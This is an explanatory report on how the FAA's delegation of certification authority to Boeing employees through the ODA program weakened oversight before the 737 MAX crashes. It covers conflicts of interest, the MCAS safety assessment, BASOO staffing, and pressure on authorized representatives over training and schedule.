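# Erosion of delegated safety authority at Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes

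## What authority did Boeing employees exercise for the FAA?

The Boeing 737 MAX, a single-aisle airliner, entered passenger service in May 2017 and crashed twice in its first two years. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing all 157. In both cases, an external sensor sent a false reading to flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots could not recover.

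The MAX had different engines from earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, and Boeing added MCAS so that the new airplane would handle like the old ones, according to the *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) of the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The software moved the horizontal stabilizer, the adjustable surface at the tail that pitches the nose up or down. It acted on the reading of one of two angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes on either side of the fuselage that measure the angle at which the airplane meets the air. MCAS activated more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian flight, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The Lion Air airplane had the same problem a day earlier, with a different crew. A third pilot, riding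 in the jump seat, worked out what was happening and told the other two to throw the switches that cut electric power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain didn't mention the switches in the maintenance log, so the next crew took off without knowing they had been used.

Boeing employees, acting on the FAA's behalf, did most of the checking for the MAX's certification, which the FAA granted less than 20 months before the first crash. By November 2016, four months before certification, Boeing was responsible for 79 of the project's 91 certification tasks, according to a count by the Transportation Department's Inspector General that the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites.

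### What the FAA certifies

No manufacturer may sell an American-built airliner for use in the United States until the FAA has certified it. A type certificate approves a design, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual finished airplane matches the approved design and is safe to operate. On 8 March 2017, Boeing received an amended type certificate for the MAX, which approved changes to a design that the FAA had first certified in 1967. Writers on the MAX sometimes confuse the two kinds of certificate, and the House report in one passage calls the March 2017 approval an "airworthiness certificate".

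Amendments follow the Changed Product Rule. The manufacturer must show that everything it changed, and any area the change affects, meets the safety rules in force on the day it applied, which for the MAX was 30 June 2012. Unaffected areas can stay under the older rules. The manufacturer can also claim an exception if a change is not significant, or if complying with the latest rule would be impractical or would not materially improve safety. The MAX was therefore certified under a mixture of rules, some of them half a century old.

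In 2019 the FAA asked an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine how the agency had certified the airplane's flight controls. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule. It found that the rule worked for changes taken one at a time but did not adequately cover their combined effect, interactions between systems, or the people flying the airplane.

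After the crashes, a Special Committee set up by the Secretary of Transportation asked experts across the field whether the MAX should have needed a new type certificate instead of an amended one. All of them said a new certificate would have brought neither more rigorous scrutiny nor a safer airplane. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX wrote to the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2020 that this was "utterly incorrect", because the amended certificate had let Boeing leave out modern safety features such as newer crew alerting systems. Both views are informed opinion, and neither settles the matter. The two sides disagree less than their language suggests, however, because the Special Committee also wanted the FAA to assess the combined effect of many changes on what a crew can safely manage.

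Each certificate depends on many smaller judgments about whether the design meets the rules. For each one, the manufacturer *shows* compliance by running tests, doing analysis and presenting the results, and the FAA *finds* compliance by officially judging that the design meets the rule. The Special Committee stressed that this division holds whether FAA staff or company employees acting for the FAA make the finding. Under delegation, therefore, one Boeing engineer can show compliance and another, acting for the FAA, can find it.

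A finding of compliance covers only one design and one rule. Christopher Hart, who chaired the international panel, warned in his covering letter that rules cannot anticipate every way complex systems interact, so an airplane may comply with every rule and still be unsafe. Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the MAX's certification complied with the regulations. If they are right, an employee could do this job exactly as the rules define it and still find a dangerous design compliant.

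### The legal basis

The power to delegate goes back to the Federal Aviation Act of 1958. Under the U.S. Code's *Issuance of certificates* (49 U.S.C. 44702(d)), the FAA's Administrator may delegate to "a qualified private person", or to an employee whom that person supervises, any matter related to the examination, testing and inspection behind a certificate. The Administrator may even delegate the issuing of the certificate. The same clause lets the Administrator withdraw a delegation at any time, for any reason the Administrator thinks appropriate, and reopen and reverse whatever the private person has done. In law, then, the FAA never gives anything away for good. (Congress put new limits on delegation in December 2020, after both crashes.)

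The FAA program that covered Boeing is called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2004) proposed the program to expand what designated organizations could approve, standardize those functions for efficiency, and let more organizations qualify. The final rule came in October 2005, and full implementation took another four years. According to the FAA's *Delegated Organizations*, companies typically receive authority over the same functions for which they would otherwise have to apply to the FAA. An aircraft manufacturer, for instance, may approve changes to its own designs.

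The regulations (14 CFR part 183, subpart D), which stand in the eCFR's *Organization Designation Authorization* (2005), the government's online edition of the federal rules, set out the parts of the arrangement:

- The *ODA holder* is the company, here Boeing. It must have the staff, facilities and experience for the work.
- The *ODA unit* is a group of at least two people inside the company who perform the authorized functions. Boeing's had about 1,500.
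- At least one *ODA administrator* must sit within the unit. The rest of the staff need the expertise to find compliance.
- A *procedures manual*, which the FAA approves in advance, lists what the unit may do and how. It also covers how the company appoints unit members, how it audits the unit, and how it communicates with FAA offices.

The unit may do only what the manual lists. The FAA may inspect the company's premises, products and records, and may suspend or end the authorization, at any time and for any reason.

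### Why the FAA delegates

The FAA delegates work to manufacturers' employees because its staff is limited and the people who know most about a new airplane work for the company that designed it. That expertise has become more important as airplanes, engines and their systems have grown more complicated, and the agency has relied increasingly on delegation over more than 50 years. Aviation authorities in other countries also have delegation programs to draw on the knowledge of manufacturers' engineers.

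The FAA meant the ODA program to leave the approval of well-understood, low-risk designs to manufacturers, so that FAA engineers could concentrate on whatever was new or critical to safety. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to FAA data reported by the Inspector General. Much of an airliner is routine engineering, so a high percentage fits the program's purpose as long as the FAA reviews the dangerous items itself. Several investigations concluded that the FAA had delegated some of those items on the MAX when it should have kept them.

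Hart noted in his letter that American airlines had only one passenger death in more than ten years, and the FAA was delegating throughout that period. This record is good evidence that delegation can be compatible with safe flying, but weaker evidence for the ODA program in particular. Boeing developed both the 787 Dreamliner and the 737 MAX under the program, and regulators grounded both, as the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure observed. The committee's staff conceded that not all of the two airplanes' faults trace back to the program, and they examined only Boeing's ODA unit.

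### One design item on its way through the unit

Suppose that Boeing redesigns the controller that regulates air pressure in the cabin. (The example is invented; the steps are those of the MAX years.)

The work begins with a certification plan, which lists the rules that apply to the controller and describes how Boeing will show that the controller meets them. On the MAX, the FAA initially let the ODA unit accept about 40 percent of the plans itself, and later let it accept more. The international reviewers, quoted on this point by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, had not seen the FAA widely delegate plan acceptance to other companies, though they had not examined those companies exhaustively.

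The FAA also decides which of the project's findings its own engineers will make (*retained* items) and which it will leave to the ODA unit (*delegated* items). For example, it could delegate the findings on the pressure controller. The FAA can change these decisions later. On the MAX, it first retained some safety documents about MCAS, then delegated them.

A design engineer then submits the data, which for a controller would include a safety assessment of how the device can fail, how bad the result would be and how likely it is. The worse the result, the rarer the failure has to be. A "hazardous" failure must have a probability of no more than one in ten million (10⁻⁷) per flight hour, while for a "minor" failure the engineer doesn't have to calculate anything. The assessment therefore depends heavily on which class the engineer picks and which figures go into the calculation.

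The MCAS assessment shows how much room for judgment there can be. To reach a probability of 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous MCAS failure, it multiplied the chance that the system would fail by a one in a thousand (10⁻³) chance that the airplane would be in a certain range of flight conditions at the time. This allowed the system itself a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, a thousand times higher than the overall figure. The Joint Authorities Technical Review did not consider this a standard industry approach. Its members believed the 10⁻³ figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests and should not be used in this kind of calculation.

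The *authorized representative* (later called an "engineering unit member") is responsible for catching such things. This Boeing employee belongs to the ODA unit and acts as the FAA for this task. The representative can question the class or the arithmetic and send the data back. If the representative approves the data, that approval is the finding of compliance, made on the FAA's authority.

Boeing managers and a group of advisors to the representatives stood between the unit's engineers and the FAA. The lead ODA administrator in the MAX years was Elizabeth Pasztor, vice president for safety, security and compliance at Boeing Commercial Airplanes. The managers and advisors passed certification matters to the Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office (BASOO), the FAA office in Seattle that oversaw the ODA unit. This arrangement was sensibly meant to spare FAA specialists a stream of individual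 inquiries, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review could not establish how anyone chose which items to raise with BASOO. The review team noted that other countries' authorities publish criteria for this choice, typically how critical an item is, how novel it is and what past experience suggests.

Boeing's procedures allowed representatives to contact BASOO, the FAA office that oversaw Boeing, directly only for technical questions about a documented FAA method of showing compliance. A representative who had doubts about the pressure controller could not just call an FAA engineer to discuss them. The international reviewers thought this restriction prevented a free exchange of concerns.

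The FAA reviews a delegated item last, if at all. It is supposed to review the representative's work according to risk before it issues the type certificate, so an item that looks low-risk on paper may get little or no attention. If the controller had been a retained item, an FAA engineer would have examined the data and made the finding, and nobody in the ODA unit could have issued an approval that depended on that finding before it was made. Boeing must keep the data behind each approval for as long as its authorization lasts so that the FAA can check it later, though the airplane may already be carrying passengers by then.

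### The conflict built into the role

People in the industry have called authorized representatives the eyes and ears of the FAA. Boeing pays them, supervises them and controls their careers. The FAA used to appoint individual engineers and deal with them directly, but under the ODA program Boeing appointed and managed them.

If the representative refuses to approve the pressure controller, the program loses time at once, and the people responsible for the schedule are the representative's own colleagues and managers. If the representative approves it wrongly, the failure may be so rare that nobody ever discovers the mistake. A conscientious engineer can resist the temptation to approve, and many surely do, but the arrangement still gives representatives a personal reason not to refuse. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure called the resulting conflict of interest inherent.

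The regulations address this problem. The eCFR text, whose wording dates from 2005, requires the ODA holder to give unit members enough authority to do their work and to ensure that no conflicting duties "or other interference" affect it. But Boeing is the ODA holder, so the company that wants the approval must also protect the person who might withhold it.

The reporting requirements have a similar gap. The holder must notify the FAA when a product it approved turns out not to meet the rules or has a condition the FAA might judge unsafe, but these sections do not require individual representatives to tell the FAA about their concerns. House staff found that this gap mattered on the MAX, where representatives raised some concerns inside Boeing that never reached the FAA.

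The case for delegation rests partly on the manufacturer's self-interest. A crash costs a manufacturer far more than a late delivery, so a well-run company has a strong reason to want honest findings. An insider may also notice what a visiting official would miss. The argument is serious, and it is strongest where the people who press for speed also expect to suffer the consequences of a mistake, and where an engineer's objection reaches somebody who can act on it.

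The House staff alleged that Boeing influenced its representatives and that the FAA had come to serve the industry it regulates, a problem known as regulatory capture. These problems are separate. Representatives who feared for their jobs could give bad findings even to a strict FAA, and a captured FAA could ignore honest findings.

### Who investigated

Several official bodies examined the MAX's certification, with very different access.

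| Body and date | Who did the work | Access |
|---|---|---|
| House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, September 2020 | Democratic staff, then the committee's majority | About 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others; two dozen official interviews; five hearings; whistleblowers |
| Joint Authorities Technical Review, October 2019 | Hart and 28 members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign or regional authorities | FAA and Boeing briefings; two weeks with compliance documents that Boeing held; flight controls only |
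| Special Committee, January 2020 | A panel that the Secretary of Transportation set up | Interviews with a wide range of experts and industry stakeholders |
| Inspector General, June 2020 | The Transportation Department's own watchdog office | FAA certification data |
| Senate Commerce Committee, from 2019 | The committee under its chairman, Roger Wicker | Testimony, including Hart's in October 2019; the Boeing engineer's letter of June 2020 |

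The House report is the most complete of these accounts, but one party's staff wrote it, and its tone is prosecutorial. It cites internal emails, interview transcripts and company surveys, many of which the committee published, so a reader can rely on a quoted email without accepting how the report characterizes it. The House staff and the international panel largely agree on delegation. Their agreement carries some weight because the panel had no stake in American party politics, but it is not fully independent because the House staff often relied on the panel's findings.

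Ali Bahrami, the FAA official who chartered the panel, ran the organization that had certified the MAX, although the FAA employees on the panel had taken no part in that work. The panel's members had about five months and did not have to agree on their recommendations. They never saw what was in any MCAS briefings that FAA staff may have received, so they could not judge how much those staff could have known.

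## How did the FAA's hold over these employees weaken?

Boeing engineers made findings for the FAA long before the ODA program began. Under the older system, the FAA appointed private individuals, one at a time, as *designated engineering representatives* (DERs). Some were independent consultants who worked for any client, and others worked for the manufacturer whose designs they checked, so the conflict of interest is older than the ODA program. But the FAA's part in the relationship later shrank at almost every point.

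When it issued the ODA rule in 2005, the FAA expected many DERs at large companies to join their employer's ODA unit and give up their individual appointments. For an engineer at Boeing, the move had these consequences:

| | DER | Authorized representative at Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the engineer | The FAA | Boeing, with little FAA involvement |
| Who supervises the work done for the FAA | An FAA point of contact | Boeing's managers of the ODA unit, while BASOO oversees the unit |
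| Whom the engineer may call | The FAA contact, as a matter of routine | Colleagues in the unit first, and the FAA only on narrow technical questions |
| What a bad decision puts at risk | The FAA appointment, and any living that depends on it | A place in a unit that Boeing runs, though the FAA can still impose consequences |

Boeing could choose its own representatives because the FAA allows this to companies with long experience as delegated organizations.

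The FAA gave up the direct line partly to reduce the number of inquiries that reached its specialists, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. There were about 1,500 representatives and only a couple of dozen FAA engineers, so answering calls could easily have taken up the engineers' working day. But the change left a Boeing employee to sort the inquiries.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that a representative with a problem had to try to resolve it inside the ODA unit before involving the FAA. Boeing allowed calls to the FAA on narrow technical matters, but the representative had to give the unit a summary of the conversation. The reviewers said only that these layers "may" prevent free communication, and they recommended direct contact without fear of reprisal. An engineer with a tentative concern might well hesitate to make a call that would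 be reported to the employer.

Even when information reached the FAA, some representatives doubted that the agency could understand it. One complained in a February 2016 internal email that some Boeing groups described in great detail how they would get through testing to certification, while others gave no detail. The representative had "no confidence that the FAA is understanding what they are accepting".

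### What a DER had to lose

A former Boeing safety engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* in May 2019 that under the old one, "we'd lose our livelihood if we didn't maintain the integrity of making decisions" as the FAA would make them. The engineer said this check no longer existed. The remark suggests that DERs had a selfish reason to be strict, which partly offset their selfish reason to please the company.

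The threat of losing designee status was weaker in practice than it sounds. Designees of any kind seldom lost it, and the process was slow. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes one case in which the FAA became concerned about a designated engineering representative's work in 1997 but did not end his appointment until January 2001, after finding that he had exceeded his authority in approving repairs and had done poor work in other instances. The threat would also have weighed less on a company employee, who could perhaps have gone back to ordinary engineering, than on a consultant, whose whole business might depend on the appointment.

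Still, even a rare punishment can influence people who believe they could face it, and the engineer was not alone in thinking that something had been lost. Whistleblowers told the Senate Commerce Committee that FAA oversight had eroded when the agency stopped closely monitoring individual designees and moved to "systems oversight" of organizations. G. Michael Collins, an FAA engineer for three decades, testified in December 2019 that in his early years managers and DERs had worked with manufacturers to correct design deficiencies. These witnesses all criticized the newer system and may remember the old one too kindly. Their accounts are most useful where the written procedures confirm that a DER answered to someone at the FAA, while an authorized representative answered to Boeing.

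### From 28 tasks to 79

The FAA also delegated more of the work to Boeing as the MAX project went on. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification tasks, or 32 percent. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87 percent (Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, 2020).

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure uses the word "tasks" for the 2013 figure and "activities" for the 2016 one, without defining either. An airliner has to meet a very large number of rules, so if 91 tasks cover the whole project, each must include many separate findings. The tasks may correspond roughly to certification plans, but not exactly, because Boeing's initial share was about 40 percent of the plans and 28 out of 87 tasks, or about a third.

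The count also gives every task the same weight. Work on cabin fittings would count as much as work on the flight controls, so 87 percent of the tasks could represent much more or much less than 87 percent of the risk. The figure was also lower than the 94 percent that four American manufacturers reached in 2018. If the two measures are at all comparable, the MAX was a fairly ordinary case of delegation.

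That supports the defense offered by Sam Graves and Garret Graves, the senior Republicans on the House committee and its aviation subcommittee. In AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement*, they read the Inspector General's timeline as evidence that the FAA had followed its certification process, and said that regulators and Boeing now had to reconsider the assumptions behind some decisions. They may well be right about the process, but then the problem extends beyond one airplane, because that process would have allowed the FAA to delegate the same items again.

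### Why the work moved

The FAA had a legitimate reason to hand over work during a project. Its engineers may keep an item until they understand it, then decide it is routine and let the ODA unit finish it. So the growth in Boeing's share of the work is not in itself evidence of pressure or neglect.

Schedule pressure and limited resources may also have led the FAA to delegate more to Boeing. According to *Delegated to Boeing*, an unattributed press article reposted on a pilots' forum, several FAA technical experts said managers had prodded them to speed up the certification. The MAX was nine months behind its main rival, the Airbus A320neo. The article also reports that the FAA cited a lack of money and staff to explain why it had delegated more to Boeing over the years. This evidence is weak because it comes from anonymous interviews in a reposted article, and it doesn't show which items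 were delegated for which reason.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that BASOO, the FAA's Boeing office, have enough experienced engineers that a shortage would not constrain its decisions to retain work rather than delegate it. This suggests that the review's members thought a shortage could do so. An office with nobody to review a difficult document can either retain it and delay the airplane or delegate it and hope that the representative is careful, and the rules for sorting items by risk do not help much with that choice.

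### How MCAS passed for routine work

The FAA first retained the safety documents on MCAS, then delegated them. This decision is the hardest to reconcile with a program meant for familiar, low-risk work.

Part of the explanation is that Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS on the MAX as "new or novel", because a version already flew on the military tanker based on the 767. The international reviewers disagreed because the two versions differed in important ways, both in what they did and in how Boeing had built them. They thought Boeing should have pointed MCAS out clearly to the FAA's technical staff.

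The certification documents also obscured how MCAS worked. Because the MAX was an amendment to an existing design, many of its documents were revisions of those for the previous 737, and Boeing spread the description of MCAS across several of them. An FAA engineer would have had to combine these descriptions to learn what the software did, which sensors it used and how far it could move the stabilizer. The reviewers concluded that the documents Boeing had to submit would not have made the key details clear to FAA technical staff.

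A *functional hazard assessment* is an analysis of what happens if a system fails or acts when it shouldn't, and ideally it influences the design. On the MAX, the FAA received the assessment information only when it was about to authorize official flight tests, too late to influence the design of MCAS. It also received only a summary, while the detailed analysis and some of the important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal documents.

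Boeing's earlier safety analysis covered MCAS operating at high speed, as it did on the tanker. During flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, but it did not update the certification plans and did not tell BASOO about the redesign in March 2016. The FAA's classification of the item, based on the old description, therefore did not change.

FAA officials concentrated on the parts of the airplane they considered high-risk, including the larger engines and the changes to the landing gear, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*. This was more or less how the program was meant to work, with scarce engineers assigned where the danger seemed greatest. But much of the information needed to recognize the danger came from Boeing.

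The reviewers, who certify aircraft for a living, said in a passage quoted in AVweb's *Review Panel* that the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety if there is adequate FAA engagement and oversight. However, they believed that FAA involvement in MCAS would likely have led to design changes that made the airplane safer.

### The size of the FAA's Boeing office

BASOO was small. The Joint Authorities Technical Review counted 45 staff, including 24 engineers, only six of whom were senior. The Inspector General counted 42 staff, including 23 engineers and three inspectors; the rest were project managers and support staff. Both put the number of Boeing representatives at about 1,500.

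On either count, each FAA engineer had between 62 and 66 representatives to oversee, and there were 250 for each senior engineer. Even these ratios overstate the office's capacity for oversight, because its engineers reviewed and approved the retained items themselves as well as auditing the ODA unit. Only the three inspectors in the Inspector General's count worked solely on oversight.

The ratio is striking, but it does not prove that the office was too small, because it leaves out how much of their time the 1,500 representatives spent on FAA work, how many findings they made, and how many of those findings needed a second look. Both counts also date from after the MAX's certification, and the office may have had more or fewer people while the airplane was being certified. Other parts of the FAA also worked on the airplane, and more engineers at BASOO would not have fixed a communication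 failure in one of them. Test pilots in the FAA's Seattle certification office knew about the 2016 redesign of MCAS because it affected their tests, but they did not tell other FAA offices.

There is also no agreed ratio to compare it with. The reviewers wrote that 24 engineers "may not be sufficient", and they could not establish how experienced the 18 below senior level were. They understood that at least some might be beginners, whom the senior engineers would have to train in addition to their other work.

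The reviewers found that BASOO had two technical staff for each Boeing airliner program, and that some of them were new engineers with limited experience of airworthiness work. Two people cannot know a whole airliner in detail. The reviewers also thought that BASOO's engineers may have lacked the technical insight to assess compliance because they had not been involved enough. Engineers who see less of an airplane learn less about it, which leaves the office with less expertise to review the next difficult item itself and can lead to more delegation.

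### Early warnings

The FAA had heard about most of these weaknesses before it certified the MAX. In November 2011 the Inspector General reported that the agency had not adequately trained its engineers for their enforcement duties under the ODA program. Some certification offices were not effectively tracking or dealing with ODA personnel who performed poorly, and the program had significantly reduced the FAA's role in approving the people who worked on its behalf.

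In another report in October 2015, while the MAX was in development, the Inspector General found that the FAA had no comprehensive way to determine how many people it needed to oversee the companies. Its engineers and inspectors lacked the guidance, tools and data analysis to prioritize their work by risk, and their findings were often about minor matters such as paperwork errors.

The case for delegation holds only if the FAA spends the time it saves on the dangerous items. In 2015 the Inspector General found overseers who often caught clerical mistakes but missed more important questions, which suggests that the FAA was getting only part of the benefit.

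The industry still wanted more delegation. In 2015, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that industry representatives said the FAA needed to expand the ODA program. Union representatives told the GAO that the agency already had too few engineers and inspectors to oversee its existing designees.

This had begun three years earlier, when Congress passed a law requiring the FAA to work with industry on problems in its certification process, including inconsistent interpretations of its rules. The FAA formed a committee chaired by Ali Bahrami, then in charge of the FAA's work on transport airplanes, and Christine Thompson, a lead advisor in Boeing's ODA organization. The plans that followed from the committee's recommendations included expanding the ODA program, from which Thompson's employer stood to gain, although it is sensible to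 ask the people who use a process how to improve it.

Those plans became part of a wider reorganization of the FAA's Aircraft Certification Service. The agency hoped to manage safety risks better and make approval decisions faster and on a more predictable schedule. Late approvals can hold up a factory and its customers. The plan shifted FAA engineers from reviewing designs before approval toward auditing companies afterwards.

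Three unions representing FAA engineers, safety specialists and other staff objected to the plan in a dissenting report on 6 February 2017, a month before the MAX received its certificate. They said it would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60 percent. They added that BASOO already put its effort into meeting Boeing's certification needs and spent few resources on oversight. They wrote that expecting a company with a large financial interest to always make the right finding "contradicts human nature".

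The unions also explained why checking later is no substitute for checking early. An audit months or years after a finding is a spot check, and they thought it unlikely to catch an unsafe feature. By then, many airplanes with the fault may be carrying passengers, and repairing the fleet will be expensive. The argument is clearly persuasive after the MAX crashes, but the unions were also defending their members' work, and their argument was a forecast rather than a measurement.

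The reorganization itself cannot have weakened the certification of the MAX because the FAA carried it out in July 2017, four months after approving the airplane. Boeing already had 79 of the 91 tasks in November 2016. The dissent is better evidence of what FAA management had been told, and its remarks about BASOO described the office as it was at the time.

The FAA could point to the safest period in the history of American airlines. In August 2018 it announced that passenger deaths, relative to the number of people flying, had fallen by 95 percent in 20 years. This record made it hard to persuade anyone that delegation had gone too far. Staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure later concluded that it had made both Boeing and the FAA complacent.

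Congress was still trying to improve the program at the time of the Lion Air crash. The FAA Reauthorization Act of October 2018 required the agency to set up a central ODA office to improve the program's performance and make delegation decisions more consistent. It also called for a panel of manufacturers, safety experts and FAA unions to recommend better oversight. The FAA opened the office in March 2019, the month of the Ethiopian Airlines crash.

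Doubts about delegation persisted among FAA employees. The MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit research organization, surveyed the FAA's aviation safety staff for the agency from October 2019 to February 2020. Among respondents in the Aircraft Certification Service, 54 percent said that the FAA did not delegate certification work appropriately, compared with 43 percent of all respondents. Only a quarter of the staff took part, and they answered after two crashes had drawn wide criticism of delegation, so the percentages may not reflect the views of the whole staff well.

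### From penalties to cooperation

The FAA could still punish a company that misused its authority. By 2015 it had 13 enforcement investigations open against Boeing, most over known problems that the company had failed to correct or been slow to report. The FAA settled them together that December. Boeing paid $12 million and risked another $24 million if it broke the agreement over the next five years. Boeing's gross profits from 2010 to 2015, when most of the violations occurred, exceeded $80 billion.

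The investigations had found Boeing employees representing the company's interests when they should have been representing the FAA's. One clause of the settlement stipulated that the holders of the ODA unit's top two positions "will not advocate" for Boeing. Under Boeing's procedures, much of what the representatives had to say would pass through the people in these positions.

*The Washington Post* reported in June 2019 that Boeing had missed some of its obligations and that the FAA had not yet imposed the further penalties. The FAA later assessed $5.4 million of those penalties because Boeing had missed improvement targets and some managers had not sufficiently prioritized following the rules, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

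In June 2015, six months before the settlement, the FAA changed its general policy on violations. Under what it now calls the Compliance Program, its staff increasingly respond to violations with counseling or training instead of civil penalties, aiming to find and fix the cause. This can work well in aviation, because regulators need people to admit mistakes and fines may discourage them from doing so.

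The GAO reported in August 2020 that enforcement actions by the FAA's aircraft certification office had fallen by 90 percent between 2012 and 2019. The new policy began in mid-2015, three years into that period, so it cannot account for the whole fall on its own unless nearly all of it came after that date. Enforcement actions could also have fallen because companies were breaking fewer rules or because the FAA was noticing fewer breaches.

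The FAA could not say which. The GAO found that the FAA had not evaluated whether the program was achieving its goals, and that no central office was responsible for overseeing it. Of the eight FAA offices the GAO examined, three had begun to study the program's effects, two had not started, and three had no plans to, including one that said the FAA had not told it to.

One case against Boeing shows how slowly the cooperative approach could move. In November 2018, the FAA opened a formal compliance action over undue pressure on representatives, unrelated to the Lion Air crash shortly before. Boeing asked for three extensions before it answered, and the FAA rejected the answer. The agency then sent two letters of investigation, in June 2019 and March 2020. According to HeraldNet, the FAA uses such letters to tell a company that it may have broken the rules. When the Inspector General published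 the timeline in June 2020, about 19 months after the case began, the FAA had still not accepted a plan to correct the problem.

### The Inspector General's audit of 2021

The Department of Transportation Inspector General's full audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, came out in February 2021, after Congress had passed new limits on delegation. Auditors found that the FAA had not yet put risk-based oversight of the ODA unit into practice, one of the failings they had reported in 2015. Engineers in the FAA's Boeing office were still struggling to balance their own certification work with overseeing Boeing's.

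AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reported that the auditors blamed limitations in the FAA's guidance and processes for a "significant misunderstanding" of the MCAS software. By their account, the agency's own methods were partly responsible, in addition to whatever Boeing failed to disclose.

The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General also found that the process and structure of Boeing's ODA did not ensure that its personnel were independent enough. More FAA engineers could review more of the representatives' findings, but this would not change who appointed or promoted the representatives. The auditors credited the FAA with having begun to develop a risk-based model and address complaints of pressure, but said it was "not clear" that the agency could identify future high-risk safety concerns at the ODA. They made 14 recommendations,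 and the FAA agreed to all of them.

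## What pressure did the authorized representatives face?

Boeing designed the MAX to stop airlines from switching to the Airbus A320neo, which used less fuel than the 737s then on sale. Peter DeFazio, the Democrat who chaired the House committee, traced the project to a 2011 phone call in which an airline that had bought only from Boeing said it would buy from Airbus. Boeing could have developed a new airplane and perhaps lost sales for a year or two. Instead it put new engines on a design from the 1960s. At a House hearing on 30 October 2019, DeFazio told Boeing's executives that he believed this choice had put pressure on the whole organization "from the top down".

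That summary came from a politician after the two crashes, and pressure on a company does not always reach the employees who make findings for the FAA. On the MAX, the connection between the two kinds of pressure is clearest in Boeing's plan to avoid any need for pilots to train in a simulator.

### The training promise

Airlines save money if pilots who already fly one version of an airplane can move to the next with little extra training. The FAA sets the minimum training by level, and Level B requires only a computer course. Boeing employees referred to a "Program directive" to keep the MAX at Level B. Under its contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing would have owed the airline $1 million per airplane if the pilots had needed simulator training. DeFazio put Southwest's order at 280 airplanes, so the clause could have cost Boeing $280 million. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive,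 told the committee he believed the clause was in the contract. He did not know whether any other customer had one.

Muilenburg denied that economics had decided the matter. He said that Boeing based its training decisions on safety, and that a pilot might fly an older 737 and a MAX on the same day. Similarity between the two airplanes does have some value for that pilot, but the Southwest contract also gave Boeing a financial reason to want it.

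The promise affected certification because newer safety rules could require new equipment, which pilots might need training to use. The FAA's Seattle Aircraft Evaluation Group, which evaluates how much training pilots need, described the problem in a May 2015 memo printed in the hearing record (U.S. House of Representatives, 2019). The group wrote that Boeing had argued for three years with BASOO, the FAA's Boeing office, that it could not meet the latest certification rules because of the effect on crew training. One system that Boeing had to add under those rules was direct lift control, which helps a pilot land if the elevator (the tail surface that raises or lowers the nose) has jammed. The group believed that pilots would need a full simulator to learn it.

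The interpretation of a rule about jammed controls could therefore affect Boeing's sales. Boeing was entitled to argue its case to the FAA, and the group acknowledged that manufacturers commonly ask for minimal training because of the cost to their customers. But an authorized representative had to consider these arguments while employed by the company making them. A representative who interpreted such a rule strictly could threaten the training promise as well as the schedule.

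An FAA employee who sent the memo to colleagues added that Boeing was already telling airlines Level B would be enough, although the FAA did not expect to decide before November 2016. In August 2016 Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, announced that the FAA had approved Level B. He credited more than three years of "tireless and collaborative efforts" by many parts of the company.

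The same goal counted against at least one safety feature. In February 2013 Boeing engineers discussed giving the MAX *synthetic airspeed*, a system already on the 787 that could help crews when the ordinary airspeed data were wrong. A technical pilot warned that making it standard would change an emergency checklist that pilots must memorize, which would probably jeopardize Level B. A year later, an internal Boeing document recommended adding the system to the 737 at the next suitable software update. It noted that the 737 was the only Boeing model with no way to replace false air data on a display with correct data.

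Boeing never put the system on the MAX. An engineer alleged in an internal complaint, which *The Seattle Times* and *The New York Times* reported in 2019, that managers had rejected the system three times because of cost and the possible effect on training. *The Seattle Times* reported that Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, made the final decision. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX program, told staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that he had not known of the proposal until he read about it in the press. He said the program had a very detailed process for considering changes and sometimes turned them down because of schedule, cost or "functionality that wasn't required".

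Leverkuhn's answer fairly describes how any large engineering project works, since no airplane can include every improvement its engineers suggest. The synthetic airspeed proposal also did not involve anyone forcing a representative to make a finding of compliance. But engineers who had watched the proposal fail would have learned which objections could influence decisions on the program. The engineer also wrote that fear of retaliation was high "despite all official assurances".

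Other engineers may have faced pressure over their pay. Representative Jesús García quoted a Boeing engineer, Adam Dickson, as saying that managers had warned in "very directly and threatening ways" that pay was at risk if employees missed their targets. Dickson was describing targets in general, so his remark doesn't show what happened to any particular finding.

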